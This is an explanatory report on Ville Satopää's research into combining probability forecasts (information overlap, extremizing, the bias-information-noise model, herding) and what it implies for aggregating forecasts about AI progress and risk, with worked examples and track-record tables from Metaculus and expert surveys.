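# What Ville Satopää's research on combining forecasts implies for forecasts about AI

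## How Satopää explains disagreement among forecasters

Ville Satopää, a statistician at the business school INSEAD, studies how to combine people's forecasts. His work is relevant to artificial intelligence because many published AI forecasts are aggregates, which are single forecasts computed from many people's forecasts. Forecasting platforms, tournaments and expert surveys ask many people how likely some AI capability or disaster is by a given date, receive widely differing answers, and publish one figure, often an average or a median. Whether the average is a good aggregate depends on why the forecasters disagree, a question Satopää has worked on since graduate school.

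### The tournaments behind the models

Satopää earned his doctorate in statistics at the Wharton School of the University of Pennsylvania, according to his INSEAD Knowledge biography. While he was there, the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), a research agency of the US intelligence community, ran tournaments in which university teams competed to predict world events. His lecture slides, *Bias, Information, Noise*, list four tournaments between 2011 and 2015, with five university groups, more than 20,000 forecasters, over 500 questions and over a million forecasts. The psychologists Barbara Mellers and Philip Tetlock led Pennsylvania's team, the Good Judgment Project. In *Mastering Forecasting*, a 2024 Thinkers50 interview, Satopää recalled that his statistical problem was how to turn the opinions of a thousand people, perhaps all different, into the single one the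 team could submit.

The questions were concrete and had deadlines, such as whether Serbia would become a candidate for EU membership by December 31, 2011, or whether Arctic sea ice would cover less area in mid-September 2014 than a year earlier. Forecasters gave a probability and could revise it any day until the outcome was settled. *Bias, Information, Noise* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, 2021) describes how the project randomly assigned some forecasters to a tutorial on probabilistic reasoning and some to teams whose members could debate each other's forecasts. At the end of each year, the project also named the most accurate 2% superforecasters and let them work together the next year. Because superforecasters were chosen for their past performance, they have no randomized control group. The paper analyzes only yes/no questions that were open for at most 180 days.

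IARPA's forecasters knew that the Brier score would measure their accuracy. To compute it, take the probability, subtract the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not), square the difference, and average over questions. Zero is perfect, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. Satopää's slides use a meteorologist who gives a 90% chance of rain on a day when it rains, then 40% and 90% on two dry days. The squared differences are 0.01, 0.16 and 0.81, for an average of about 0.33, most of it from one confident miss. (The slides print 0.32 for the middle day, which is a slip.)

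Because the error is squared, forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the probability they believe. If a forecaster believes the probability is p and reports t, the expected score is p(1 − t)² + (1 − p)t², which is smallest, and therefore best, only when t = p. Statisticians call any score with this property a proper scoring rule.

### Errors around the same evidence, or different evidence

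Averaging came into statistics from measurement. In the Thinkers50 interview, Satopää gives the example of astronomers who measure a planet's position many times. Each reading is slightly off, some in one direction and some in the other, so the errors cancel out in the average. The measurement-error explanation of disagreement applies the same idea to forecasting. On this explanation, everyone looks at the same evidence, some people overrate it, others underrate it, and the truth is somewhere in the middle.

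Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar (2014), in *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity*, found this hard to believe as an account of political forecasting. It requires a "true" probability that everyone is trying to estimate, and people who apply the same procedure to the same data while making many small mistakes. They proposed instead that forecasters disagree because they hold different pieces of evidence. For example, one person may follow Finnish politics more closely than another. Even two people with the same newspaper may use different parts of it, since someone who thinks elections depend on the economy will read only the economic news. A forecast therefore depends on the evidence a forecaster has *and uses*, and Satopää calls this share of the relevant evidence partial information.

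Their coin example shows why the distinction changes the arithmetic. A basket holds one fair coin and one two-headed coin. Someone draws a coin at random, and two forecasters must say how likely it is to be the two-headed one. Each sees one flip come up heads. The two-headed coin is twice as likely as the fair coin to land heads, so each forecaster correctly says 2/3.

If both forecasters watched the same flip, they have one piece of evidence between them, and the right aggregate is still 2/3. If they watched separate flips of the coin, they saw two heads between them, which the two-headed coin is four times as likely to produce as a fair one, so the right aggregate is 4/5. Any weighted average of 2/3 and 2/3 is 2/3, so no weighting of the two forecasts can produce 4/5. The forecasts are identical in the two cases, so whoever combines them has to learn or assume from elsewhere how far the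 forecasters rely on the same evidence, which is their information overlap.

Averaging is the right way to combine forecasts if forecasters disagree because of error. But if they disagree because they have different evidence, averaging treats their knowledge as error, and the combined forecast is under-confident. Satopää and colleagues cite a general result by Ranjan and Gneiting (2010) that the average of several forecasts is under-confident even when every forecaster is calibrated, meaning that events given a 35% chance happen 35% of the time.

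Satopää says in the interview that simple averages performed poorly in the tournament and that the team could systematically improve them by moving them closer to zero or 100%. For example, a 20% average would move toward zero and a 65% average toward 100%. The team noticed this before it had a theory to explain it. Forecasting researchers call this adjustment extremizing, which means moving an aggregate further from a reference point, often 50% or the base rate (how often events of that kind happen). How far the aggregate should move depends on how much the forecasters' information overlaps.

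Another solution is to share the evidence before anyone forecasts. In INSEAD Knowledge's *Making the Crowd Wiser*, Satopää describes a consumer-electronics firm whose sales, operations and finance departments began to pool their information in a common folder and then each make a forecast from it. Averaging is safe again when the departments have roughly the same information. The firm's forecasting accuracy rose from 58% to 85%, but it also began to weight departments by their track records and put an independent team in charge, so the improvement can't all be credited to the shared folder. Satopää adds that people may not understand evidence from outside their own field even when they have it.

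### Bias, information and noise

The 2014 paper makes the simplifying assumption that every forecaster is calibrated and that all disagreement comes from differences in evidence. Satopää's later work drops this assumption. He dates the change to when Mellers showed him a histogram of forecasts and remarked on how much noise there was. He asked how she knew it was noise, since some of the spread could come from people knowing different things. That exchange led to the BIN model, which splits forecasting error into bias, lack of information and noise.

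Satopää and colleagues introduce the three terms with a game. In each of many rounds, a researcher tosses a fair coin twice and forecasters give the probability of two heads, which has a base rate of 0.25. The table shows several forecasters in this game. Variance measures how much a person's forecasts move from round to round, and covariance measures how far they move together with the outcome. The set-ups come from the paper, and the Brier scores and some of the other entries were calculated from them for this report.

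| What the forecaster sees and believes | Forecasts | Average | Variance | Covariance with outcome | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sees nothing | always 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.1875 |
| Sees the first toss | 0 or 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.0625 | 0.0625 | 0.125 |
| Sees nothing, thinks heads has a 0.6 chance | always 0.36 | 0.36 | 0 | 0 | 0.1996 |
| Sees the first toss, thinks heads has a 0.6 chance | 0 or 0.6 | 0.30 | 0.09 | 0.075 | 0.13 |
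| Sees an unrelated toss, takes it for the first | 0 or 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.0625 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Sees one real and one unrelated toss, takes both for real | 0 or 1 | 0.25 | 0.1875 | 0.0625 | 0.25 |

The person who sees the first toss forecasts 0 after tails and 0.5 after heads. All the variation in these forecasts tracks the outcome, so their variance equals their covariance with the outcome, and all of it is information. Believing that the coin favours heads pushes the average forecast above 0.25. This is bias, a systematic tendency to give probabilities that are too high or too low. Reacting to an unrelated toss moves the forecasts as much as reacting to a real one, but this movement is noise because it has no connection to the outcome. In the last row, the variance is 0.1875, of which 0.0625 covaries with the outcome and the remaining 0.125 is noise.

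In this game, a forecaster's expected Brier score, which measures accuracy, equals 0.1875 (the variance of the outcome), plus the squared bias, minus the information, plus the noise. For the last row that gives 0.1875 − 0.0625 + 0.125 = 0.25. This forecaster has as much information as the one in the second row, but the noise is larger than the information, so the score is worse than the 0.1875 of someone who knows only the base rate and always forecasts it.

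### The model

We can't list the possible cases for a war or an election as we can for coin tosses, so Satopää and colleagues imagine a pool of past and future signals, some favouring the event and some counting against it. The sum of the relevant signals is Z*, and the event happens if Z* is positive. Nobody observes Z*. A forecaster samples some of the signals, perhaps mixes in irrelevant ones, perhaps reads them all a bit too favourably, and forms an estimate of the total, called Z. Satopää and colleagues assume that Z* and Z both follow bell curves. They fix the variance of Z* at 1 and set its average so that the probability of a positive Z* equals the base rate. For a base rate of 25%, the average is about −0.67.

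With E for the average, Var for the variance and Cov for the covariance, the definitions are:

- **Bias** = E[Z] − E[Z*], the amount by which the forecaster's impression is too high or too low on average. It can be any number, and zero means none.
- **Information** = Cov(Z, Z*), the extent to which the impression moves with the sum that decides the event. It runs from 0 (knows nothing) to 1 (knows everything).
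- **Noise** = Var(Z) − Cov(Z, Z*), whatever movement in the impression is left over. It starts at 0 and has no upper limit.

Working with hidden sums instead of probabilities makes it easier to separate bias from noise. In the fourth row of the table, a mistaken belief about the coin raises the average forecast and also spreads the forecasts out, so 0.015 of the variance looks like noise even though the forecaster saw nothing irrelevant. On the scale of Z, bias shifts only the average and noise increases only the variance.

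The forecaster then turns the impression into a probability:

forecast = Φ(Z / √(1 − information))

Φ converts a number into a probability by giving the share of a standard bell curve that lies below it, so Φ(0) is 50% and Φ(1) is about 84%. The formula follows from the forecaster's belief that the impression is free of bias and noise. If so, Z* equals Z plus the signals still unseen, which have a variance of 1 − information. The formula divides Z by the square root of that variance, which is the standard deviation of the unseen signals. For a given Z, the divisor shrinks as information grows, and the forecast moves towards 0 or 100%. An impression of Z = 0.5 becomes a forecast of 71% when information is 0.2, and of 87% when it is 0.8.

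The model assumes that forecasters do not know about their own bias and noise. Without this assumption it could not be estimated, because people who knew how noisy they were would discount their impressions, and their forecasts would be indistinguishable from those of noise-free but poorly informed forecasters. For example, Satopää and his coauthors simulate untrained individuals with information of 0.2 and noise of 1.0. If these forecasters were fully aware of their noise, they would look like noise-free forecasters with information of only 0.03. The researchers defend the assumption by arguing that people who want a good Brier score will already have removed any error they know about, so they must be unaware of whatever error remains. That seems reasonable for volunteers in a scored tournament, but less obviously so where forecasts are not scored.

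We also can't distinguish bias from noise using one event. If forty people put 80% on something that fails to happen, we can't tell whether they always lean high or were unlucky this once. Satopää and his coauthors therefore need many resolved questions, and their comparisons of groups used between 87 and 191. They estimate averages for a group of forecasters and treat outcomes as independent across questions. This was roughly true in the tournament data, since forecasts on pairs of questions had an average correlation of 0.12. They also recoded every question so that "yes" meant a change from the status quo, which makes bias a tendency to expect too much or too little change.

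Adding bias and noise to the model improved its predictions of tournament forecasts held back for testing. Differences in information alone therefore did not fully explain the forecasters' disagreement, even in the data that had suggested they did. Training, teaming and selecting superforecasters all helped mainly by reducing noise.

### What Satopää has said about AI

Satopää's public comments on AI and forecasting are nearly always about AI as the forecaster. In the 2024 interview, he wondered whether a language model might one day predict one-off events better than people do, and answered, "Maybe. We're not quite there yet." For the near term he favoured combining machines with human experts, and described a project with a pharmaceutical company to forecast the outcomes of clinical trials. A machine estimates a starting probability from the record of similar drugs, human experts adjust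 it for what they know about the drug being tested, and a second machine corrects the experts' habitual errors.

Satopää has since co-written *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) with Tetlock and others. The researchers trained a language model on 7,076 questions drawn from the news and tested it on 965 more, with horizons of 7 to 90 days. Training with the Brier score as the reward cut the model's own Brier score from 0.186 to 0.165. A version rewarded with a logarithmic score performed almost identically, but in the BIN model's estimates, more of its gain came from lower noise and more of the Brier-trained version's gain came from information. This difference held when the researchers trained both versions again. They leave a comparison with human forecasters' error profiles to later work, so the paper doesn't answer the question from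 2024.

His other statements concern AI as a tool at work. BusinessBecause's *AI In Business* quotes him as saying that people should treat AI "as a co-pilot not as an autopilot". Two INSEAD Knowledge articles also discuss AI. *AI Transformation Is Not About Tech*, which he co-wrote on why companies struggle to adopt AI, calls the technology's evolution "exponential". *A Revolution in Governance*, on company boards, says that AI's future impact "remains unknown". Neither article puts a probability or a date on anything AI might do. The implications of his models for forecasts about AI have to be inferred, starting from the mathematics and the tournament evidence.

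## Extremizing when AI forecasters share much of their information

In the coin example, the correct aggregate of two identical forecasts depended on whether the forecasters had watched the same flip. Satopää and colleagues generalize this in the same 2014 paper with a model that shows how far to extremize, given how much information the forecasters share.

### From overlap to an aggregate

The model works like the BIN model with no bias, no noise and a base rate of 50%. If a forecaster sees a share δ of the evidence and the signals in that share add up to X, the forecast is Φ(X / √(1 − δ)), where 1 − δ is again the variance of the unseen signals.

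Suppose two forecasters each say 70% and each hold a fifth of the evidence, so δ = 0.2. If their evidence is entirely separate, the right aggregate takes three steps:

1. Work back from each forecast to the evidence behind it. Φ gives 70% at 0.524, so X = 0.524 × √0.8 = 0.469 for each forecaster.
2. Add up the evidence. The total is 0.938, and the two forecasters have now seen two fifths of the pool, which leaves an unseen variance of 0.6.
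3. Turn the total back into a probability: Φ(0.938 / √0.6) = Φ(1.211), or about 89%.

If both forecasters have the *same* fifth of the information, the second adds nothing, so the total stays at 0.469, the unseen variance stays at 0.8, and the combined forecast is again 70%.

For cases in between, let each of N forecasters share a proportion λ of their evidence with every other, and let S be the sum of everyone's X. The right aggregate is then

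Φ( (S / k) / √(1 − Nδ / k) ), where k = 1 + (N − 1)λ.

The formula adds up the evidence when none of it overlaps (k = 1) and takes an average when all of it does (k = N). Our two forecasters' combined forecast should be 77% if they share half their evidence and 72% if they share four fifths. Adding more forecasters doesn't help much when overlap is high. Twenty people who all say 70% and share four fifths of their evidence should have a combined forecast of only 75%. The result also depends on how much evidence each forecaster has. If two forecasters have each seen a different two fifths of the pool, they have seen 80% of it between them, and their two 70% forecasts should become 97%.

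### One power for the odds

Forecasting teams often use a simpler formula with a single number to choose. It converts each probability p into odds, p / (1 − p), so that 70% becomes 2.33. It then takes the geometric mean of the odds (multiply the N odds together and take the Nth root) and raises it to a power d:

aggregate odds = (geometric mean of odds)^d

A power of 1 leaves the aggregate unchanged, and a higher power pushes it away from 50%. For the two forecasters above, the right power is about 2.4 if they share no information, 1.4 if they share half of it and 1.1 if they share four fifths.

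In *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model*, Satopää, Baron and colleagues (2014) tested a one-parameter aggregator of this kind on more than 1,300 experts' forecasts of 69 geopolitical events. It beat several widely used methods. Having only one parameter makes it less likely to overfit, though 69 events is a small sample.

The best extremizing power depends on more than how much information the forecasters share. In *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme*, Baron, Mellers and colleagues (2014) point out that random error also pulls the average towards 50%, because a forecast of 95% has more room to err downwards than upwards. This doesn't affect the median. Forecasters also stay closer to 50% because they know they lack much of the evidence, and none of them allows for what the others know. This affects both the average and the median.

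The tournament data fit the overlap explanation reasonably well. Satopää and colleagues report that the average forecast of a team of superforecasters often needed little or no extremizing. Team members knew a lot and worked together, so each forecast already contained most of what the team knew. Forecasters who rated their own expertise highly also needed less extremizing. Some extremizing can still help superforecasters, however. On 123 events forecast by 44 of them, the formula with k had a Brier score of 0.123, against 0.132 for the simple average, when δ and λ were estimated from the forecasts themselves.

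Sometimes the aggregate should move towards the reference point instead of away from it, which Powell, Satopää and colleagues call anti-extremizing in *Skew-Adjusted Extremized-Mean*. The BIN model shows when this would help. Suppose everyone in a crowd says 70% based on the same fifth of the evidence, and everyone has also reacted to the same irrelevant signals, with noise as large as the information. Averaging can't remove an error that everyone shares, and the right aggregate is about 60%. That figure is calculated from the model's definitions and is not a tournament result, but shared noise is a concern for AI forecasts if everyone reads the same overexcited commentary.

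### The reference point matters most for small risks

So far the reference point has been 50%. Satopää and Ungar (2015), in *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts*, argue that an aggregate should move away from the base rate instead. In their example, it rains on 20% of days in a region. If the average forecast for tomorrow is 30%, the forecasters have seen signs of rain. Pushing the aggregate towards zero because 30% is below 50% would go against their evidence.

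The difference is much larger for small risks. Suppose two people start from a 1% chance of some disaster, and separate pieces of evidence bring each of them to 3%. Each piece roughly triples the odds, so together they multiply the odds by about nine, and the right aggregate is near 9%. Extremizing away from 50% would instead give an aggregate below 3%.

The next table uses invented forecasts of 1%, 3% and 10%. Their geometric mean of odds corresponds to a probability of about 3.2%. Throughout the table, the ratio of the aggregate odds to the reference odds is raised to the power 1.5.

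| Reference point | Aggregate after extremizing |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.6% |
| 10% | 1.7% |
| 3.2% | 3.2% |
| 1% | 5.5% |

With the same three forecasts and the same power, the answers differ by a factor of nine. For a question about AI catastrophe, that choice could easily matter more than whether to extremize.

There is also no agreed base rate for AI catastrophe. It has never happened, so the rate depends on which other events count as similar. New technologies have not wiped out humanity so far, which suggests a rate close to zero, but someone who compares AI to a more capable species displacing a less capable one will start much higher. The model requires a probability that forecasters shared before they looked at their own evidence, and people who start from different comparisons don't have one.

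A commenter on a forum post about extremizing suggested moving the experts' aggregate forecast away from that of well-calibrated generalists who know little about the subject. Doing this for AI risk would mean assuming that the experts were right to depart from the generalists, which is a large part of what the two groups disagree about.

### What Metaculus does, and what extremizing would add

Metaculus, a forecasting platform with many AI questions, publishes the Community Prediction, which it describes as the median of users' forecasts, with recent ones weighted more heavily. It also used to compute the Metaculus Prediction, which it described as weighting people by past performance and extremizing the result. It deprecated that aggregate in November 2024, so the number people now quote from Metaculus is not extremized. On questions that resolved in 2021, the two had nearly equal Brier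 scores, 0.107 for the Metaculus Prediction and 0.108 for the Community Prediction.

In the post mentioned above, *Principled extremizing of aggregated forecasts*, Jaime Sevilla (2021) tested several aggregates on 899 resolved yes/no questions from Metaculus. Every method in these results gives more weight to recent forecasts.

| Aggregate | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Median | 0.121 |
| Geometric mean of odds | 0.116 |
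| The same, power 1.55, away from 50% | 0.111 |
| The same, power from theory, away from 50% | 0.111 |
| The same, power from theory, away from 36% | 0.106 |

Sevilla chose the power of 1.55 in hindsight, because it did about best on these same 899 questions. If a crowd is at all under-confident, some power will always improve its past forecasts, but the next hundred questions may need a different power, especially if the forecasters have learned from their scores. Sevilla raises the same concern about the power in the 2014 test of 69 events.

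The "power from theory" is an attempt to get around this. It comes from a result by Eric Neyman and Tim Roughgarden, who imagine that you choose an aggregation method and an adversary then chooses who knows what to make your method do as badly as possible. The adversary is constrained by a condition that roughly means each extra forecaster adds less than the one before. For a large crowd, the best factor by which to move an average away from its reference point is then √3, about 1.73. Sevilla notes that this is within the range of best-fitting powers from the 2014 test.

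Nobody fitted the power of 1.73 to Metaculus questions, so its success there is better evidence than the success of 1.55. But the 36% reference point is the share of these questions that resolved yes, which Sevilla could know only after they resolved. He found weak evidence that this share is fairly stable over time. Neyman cautions that the theory concerns estimates of quantities, not odds, and he thinks the power should ultimately come from data. He also suspects that one should extremize less when forecasters disagree less, because agreement suggests that their information overlaps.

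The 899 questions cover all subjects. An average gain across Metaculus doesn't tell us the right power for its AI questions, where the overlap and the share of yes answers may both be different. (How accurate Metaculus has been on AI is a separate matter, taken up in the next section.)

### When forecasters can see the crowd's number

Metaculus hides the Community Prediction for a while after a question opens, so that the first few forecasts don't anchor the later ones. After that, forecasters can see it unless they choose to hide it. Those who then move their forecasts towards it may be learning from it, or may just not want to stand out.

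Jia, Keppo and Satopää (2023), in *Herding in Probabilistic Forecasts*, model the second motive. Each expert has one public signal, which everyone sees, and one private signal. The expert wants to be accurate but also to stay close to the others, and r, a number between 0 and 1, is the weight on closeness. Experts who herd rely too heavily on the public signal and report too much uncertainty.

Satopää's 2021 slides on this work give an example where the true value is 0, an expert's private signal is 0 and the public signal is 1. The private signal is twice as precise as the public one. An expert who cared only about accuracy would forecast 0.33, with a variance of 0.67. With r at 0.75, the forecast rises to 0.67 and the variance to 1.56.

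If the private signals of a large crowd of such experts average out at the truth, their average forecast is still 0.67. The remedy is to move it away from the *public signal*, which may mean moving it towards the base rate or away from it. Ordinary extremizing moves it away from the base rate regardless of the public signal, so it could make the error worse. The same would apply to Metaculus if the Community Prediction acts as the public signal, but this is an inference, because the experts in the model forecast at the same moment and never see each other's numbers. The slides leave aggregation under herding to future research. *Bayesian herd detection for dynamic data* (Keppo and Satopää, 2024) comes closer to Metaculus by modelling people who receive partly overlapping information over time.

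*Harnessing the Wisdom of Crowds* reports experiments on Estimize, a platform where users forecast company earnings. The experiments restricted what randomly selected users could see. Seeing more public information made individual forecasts better but the consensus worse, because users gave less weight to what they knew privately. Estimize then switched to hiding others' forecasts.

Herding also makes overlap hard to measure, since forecasts can be similar because people share evidence or because they copy each other. Satopää's slides show that researchers can separate the two given enough questions, but only if forecasters state a range of uncertainty rather than a single number. When he and his co-authors applied this method to the European Central Bank's survey of economic forecasters, they found that herding varied over time and was lower for forecasts four or five years ahead. This is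 mildly reassuring for long-range AI forecasts, although economists surveyed by a central bank are a rather different group from AI forecasters.

### How much do AI forecasters share?

None of these papers estimates information overlap among people who forecast AI, so the case has to rest on indirect evidence.

AI forecasters probably share much of their information. Benchmark results, model releases and trends in computing power are public, and people who forecast AI as a hobby or for a living tend to follow all of them. Forecasters also share their reasoning. Metaculus' *Less Noise, More Truth* says the platform encourages them to explain their forecasts in the comments and learn from each other. This is good for the individual forecasts, but it leaves less unshared information for extremizing to recover.

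But some people know things that others don't. Staff at an AI company may have seen unpublished results, and a specialist in chip manufacturing will know about bottlenecks that a software engineer doesn't. Partial information also depends on what people use. An economist who reads a report on a new model may think about how slowly firms adopt technology, while a machine-learning researcher who reads the same report may think about the next training run.

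If AI risk forecasters are calibrated, the spread of their forecasts is evidence against overlap in their information, since calibrated forecasters who used identical evidence would give identical answers. But bias and noise also spread forecasts out, and it takes resolved questions to tell these apart from real differences in knowledge.

Forecasters answering short-range questions about public benchmarks seem likely to share much of their information, so an extremizing power only a little above 1 is easier to defend than 1.73. Forecasters of AI catastrophe seem to share most of the facts but disagree about which ones matter. If that disagreement reflects different useful evidence, the aggregate should move away from the base rate, and if it reflects noise, the aggregate should move toward it. Without resolved questions or an agreed base rate, publishing the plain aggregate and the spread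 is more honest than publishing an extremized figure.

### Extremizing a date

Many AI forecasts are dates, such as the year in which an AI will match human experts at most tasks. There is no 0 or 100% to push a date towards. Satopää and Ungar solve this by moving the forecast away from the average outcome for quantities of that kind, which they call the marginal mean:

extremized forecast = reference + α × (weighted average − reference)

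An α above 1 extremizes. α, the reference and the forecasters' weights are chosen together to minimize squared error on a set of questions with known answers.

In simulations with five forecasters, the best α was 5.0 when nobody's information overlapped and 1.3 when most of it did. It was 5.0 without overlap because the right aggregate then adds up the five forecasters' departures from the reference, and a sum of five numbers is five times their average. Extremizing cut the squared error from 0.70 to 0.20 without overlap, but only from 0.79 to 0.78 with high overlap. The best possible aggregate with high overlap had an error of 0.68, which the simple formula couldn't reach because it can't subtract the information that everyone shares.

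When the method is applied to the arrival date of human-level AI, the result depends heavily on the reference and α. If the average forecast were 2040 and α were 1.3, a reference of 2060 would give an extremized date of 2034, while a reference of 2035 would give mid-2041. With a reference of 2060 and an α of 5, the extremized date would be 1960. Using the logarithm of the years remaining would at least keep the date in the future, but neither the reference nor α could be estimated from past arrivals, because human-level AI arrives once or never.

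The average date may not exist. Metaculus lets forecasters on many date questions put some probability beyond the last date on the scale, and nobody can average "later than that, or never" with 2040. The median date still exists as long as less than half the probability lies beyond the last date.

One could instead use the power formula to extremize the probability that the AI arrives by each date. With 50% as the reference point, this can't change the median date, because a probability of 50% stays at 50%. It only narrows the range around that date, which makes the crowd look surer of it. For example, if the crowd gave a 25% chance of arrival by one year and a 75% chance by a later year, a power of 1.5 would change those probabilities to 16% and 84%.

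## What averaging can and cannot correct in forecasts of AI progress

Extremizing makes a crowd's forecast more confident, which helps only if the crowd already leans toward the correct outcome. It may lean toward the wrong one if its members all make the same mistake. The BIN model estimates how much of people's error in the geopolitical tournaments was bias and how much was noise that averaging can remove.

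### Where the tournament forecasters went wrong

Satopää and colleagues compared pairs of groups on their forecasts 30 days before each question resolved. The table shows three of the six comparisons, with the first group's estimate before the arrow and the second group's after it.

| Groups compared | Bias | Information | Noise | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained → trained individuals | 0.46 → 0.45 | 0.34 → 0.34 | 0.91 → 0.70 | 0.21 → 0.19 |
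| Trained individuals → trained teams | 0.42 → 0.31 | 0.31 → 0.45 | 0.77 → 0.54 | 0.19 → 0.14 |
| Trained teams → superforecasters | 0.22 → −0.09 | 0.44 → 0.60 | 0.65 → 0.28 | 0.14 → 0.08 |

Training reduced individuals' noise by almost a quarter but barely improved their bias or information. This was surprising because the project had designed the training to reduce biases such as ignoring base rates. Working in teams improved all three components. Superforecasters had more information than ordinary trained teams and less than half the noise. The lower noise accounted for the largest part of their advantage.

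Satopää and colleagues also estimated how much removing each kind of error would improve a forecaster's accuracy. The gain depends on which other errors have already been removed, because good information helps little when a forecaster's judgments are very noisy. They therefore averaged the gain over every possible order of removal. By this measure, removing noise would cut the Brier score of the less accurate group in a comparison by about 50%. Removing bias or completing the group's information would each cut it by about 25%.

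The researchers say they can't completely rule out that the noise estimate includes some systematic error that the model has no term for. Lower bias also explained more of the improvement from training and teamwork when forecasts were made further from resolution. The estimates go back only 60 days before resolution, while AI forecasts often look years ahead, so bias may matter more for them.

In *Decomposing the effects of crowd-wisdom aggregators*, Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues (2023) applied many aggregation methods to tournament forecasts and found that simple averaging works almost entirely by reducing noise. Prediction markets and Bayesian aggregators, which use an explicit probability model to combine forecasts, also reduced bias and extracted more of the information spread across the crowd. Published averages and medians of AI forecasts therefore probably correct little except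 noise, and only the noise that differs from person to person.

### A bias that everyone shares

Suppose an event has a 50% chance of happening, and everyone in a crowd reads the situation 0.5 too low on the probit scale. This is the scale of the impression Z that forecasters turn into a probability. If the crowd has no noise and no information, everyone says Φ(−0.5), or 31%, so the average is 31% however large the crowd is. Extremizing the average with a power of 1.5 moves it further from 50%, to 23%. The expected Brier score is 0.25 for an unbiased crowd, 0.29 for the biased one and 0.32 after extremizing.

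Adding 0.5 to the crowd's reading would fix the bias, but anyone doing so would need to know its direction and size for this kind of question. The tournaments are a poor guide to AI. About 19% of the tournament questions ended in a change from the status quo, and most groups Satopää and colleagues studied gave change too high a probability. Untrained individuals had a bias of 0.46 in that direction. Correcting the crowd above for that same bias would lower its 31% to 17%, even further from the true 50%.

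### The record on AI so far

In 2019, the funder Open Philanthropy commissioned 111 questions about AI progress from Metaculus, with horizons from six months to more than six years. By June 2023, 69 had resolved unambiguously. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* tests for bias by measuring where the true answer fell within each forecast distribution. If forecasts are unbiased, the true answer should fall in the lowest tenth of the distribution about as often as in any other tenth. The paper found no evidence of bias across all the questions taken together.

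But this was partly because opposite errors cancelled out. Metaculus underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of relevant publications. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (2026) similarly warns that pooling prediction-market questions on different subjects can hide large differences in calibration. So it is only mildly reassuring that *The knowability of the future* found about a million market contracts well calibrated overall, since those on AI could be badly calibrated without changing the overall result much.

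In a newer test, the AI Digest survey asked 421 people around the start of 2025 to forecast AI progress by the end of that year. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, compared their median forecasts with what happened.

| Question | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research problems (human experts' baseline = 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, fixing real software issues | 88% | 80.9% |
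| Cybench, professional hacking-competition tasks | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple computer tasks | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, extremely hard mathematics | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16bn | $30.4bn |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | 2% | 0.625% |

The benchmark medians were mostly close, with one clear miss on Cybench. The revenue forecast was only about half the outcome. Part of the gap comes from the survey's outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion, when the companies' revenue was already about $6.4 billion. But many respondents expected revenue to double or triple, and it grew almost fivefold. Even tripling the correct starting figure gives only about $19 billion.

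These errors go in both directions, so the survey alone is weak evidence of a general bias. The respondents, whom AI Digest recruited mainly through its newsletter and posts on X, were also unusually bullish. Half of them expected machines to outperform humans at every task by 2030. If the respondents were roughly right about benchmarks, more typical forecasters' predictions were probably too low.

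The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel points the same way. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), known as LEAP, describes monthly surveys of computer scientists, economists and other experts, alongside the general public. Superforecasters answer too. The writer Benjamin Todd, who is on the panel, scored several of its questions in October 2026. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reports that:

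- Todd forecast a FrontierMath score of 32% by the end of 2026, which was higher than most forecasts. AI reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026.
- On LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, Todd's 23% for the end of 2026 was well above average. AI reached 53% a year early.
- Most forecasters expected AI to manage three-hour tasks with 80% reliability by the end of 2026. It did so in April.
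- Most expected people to use AI for 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, and the figure was 5.7%.
- Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have $90 billion in annualized revenue by the end of 2026. The two companies had $100 billion by July.

Superforecasters and the public were the least accurate, and the experts did somewhat better. Todd adds that most forecasters were right to expect no large effects on GDP or employment by now.

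The largest miss was on the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous mathematics problems that each carry a $1 million prize. The research group AI Impacts surveyed more than 1,000 AI researchers in December 2024, and their median estimate for when AI would solve an open problem of this kind was about 2054. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) says that in the summer of 2026 top human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one that year. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one in September.

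So tournament forecasters expected too much change, and many AI forecasters expected too little. This is less of a contradiction than it sounds. In the tournaments, the status quo usually meant that nothing happened, whereas in AI it is a rising trend. Someone who expects the Cybench score to go from 35% to 62% expects plenty of change and can still be too low. Epoch AI suggests that respondents missed on Cybench partly because they didn't extrapolate the existing trend, and partly because they thought companies would be reluctant to report high scores for hacking. Nor do forecasters underestimate every technology. In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament they overestimated climate technology, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*

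### A lasting bias or one fast period

Some of the experts Alexander spoke to don't agree that there is a problem. One argument for their view is that the outcomes being forecast share a cause, since a better model raises scores on many benchmarks at once, and probably revenue too. Epoch AI notes that scores on the survey's five benchmarks are quite correlated, perhaps because they reflect the same underlying capability.

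Suppose forecasters think there is a 20% chance of a fast year in which ten AI milestones all arrive, and that otherwise none will. They should give each milestone 20%. If the fast year comes, all ten forecasts look far too low and the Brier score is 0.64, although nobody made a mistake. If the milestones were independent, the chance of all ten arriving would be about one in ten million, so anyone who assumed independence would conclude that the forecasters were badly biased.

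The BIN model assumes that questions are independent. Satopää and colleagues report that the model's estimates are robust to mild to moderate dependence, but they warn about subjects such as macroeconomics, where many outcomes may come from one underlying process. They compare dependent questions to an exam in which the answer to one question hints at the answer to another. Dependence reduces the effective sample size. For example, if forecasters' errors on any two of 20 AI questions have a correlation of 0.5, the 20 questions measure average bias only about as well as two independent ones.

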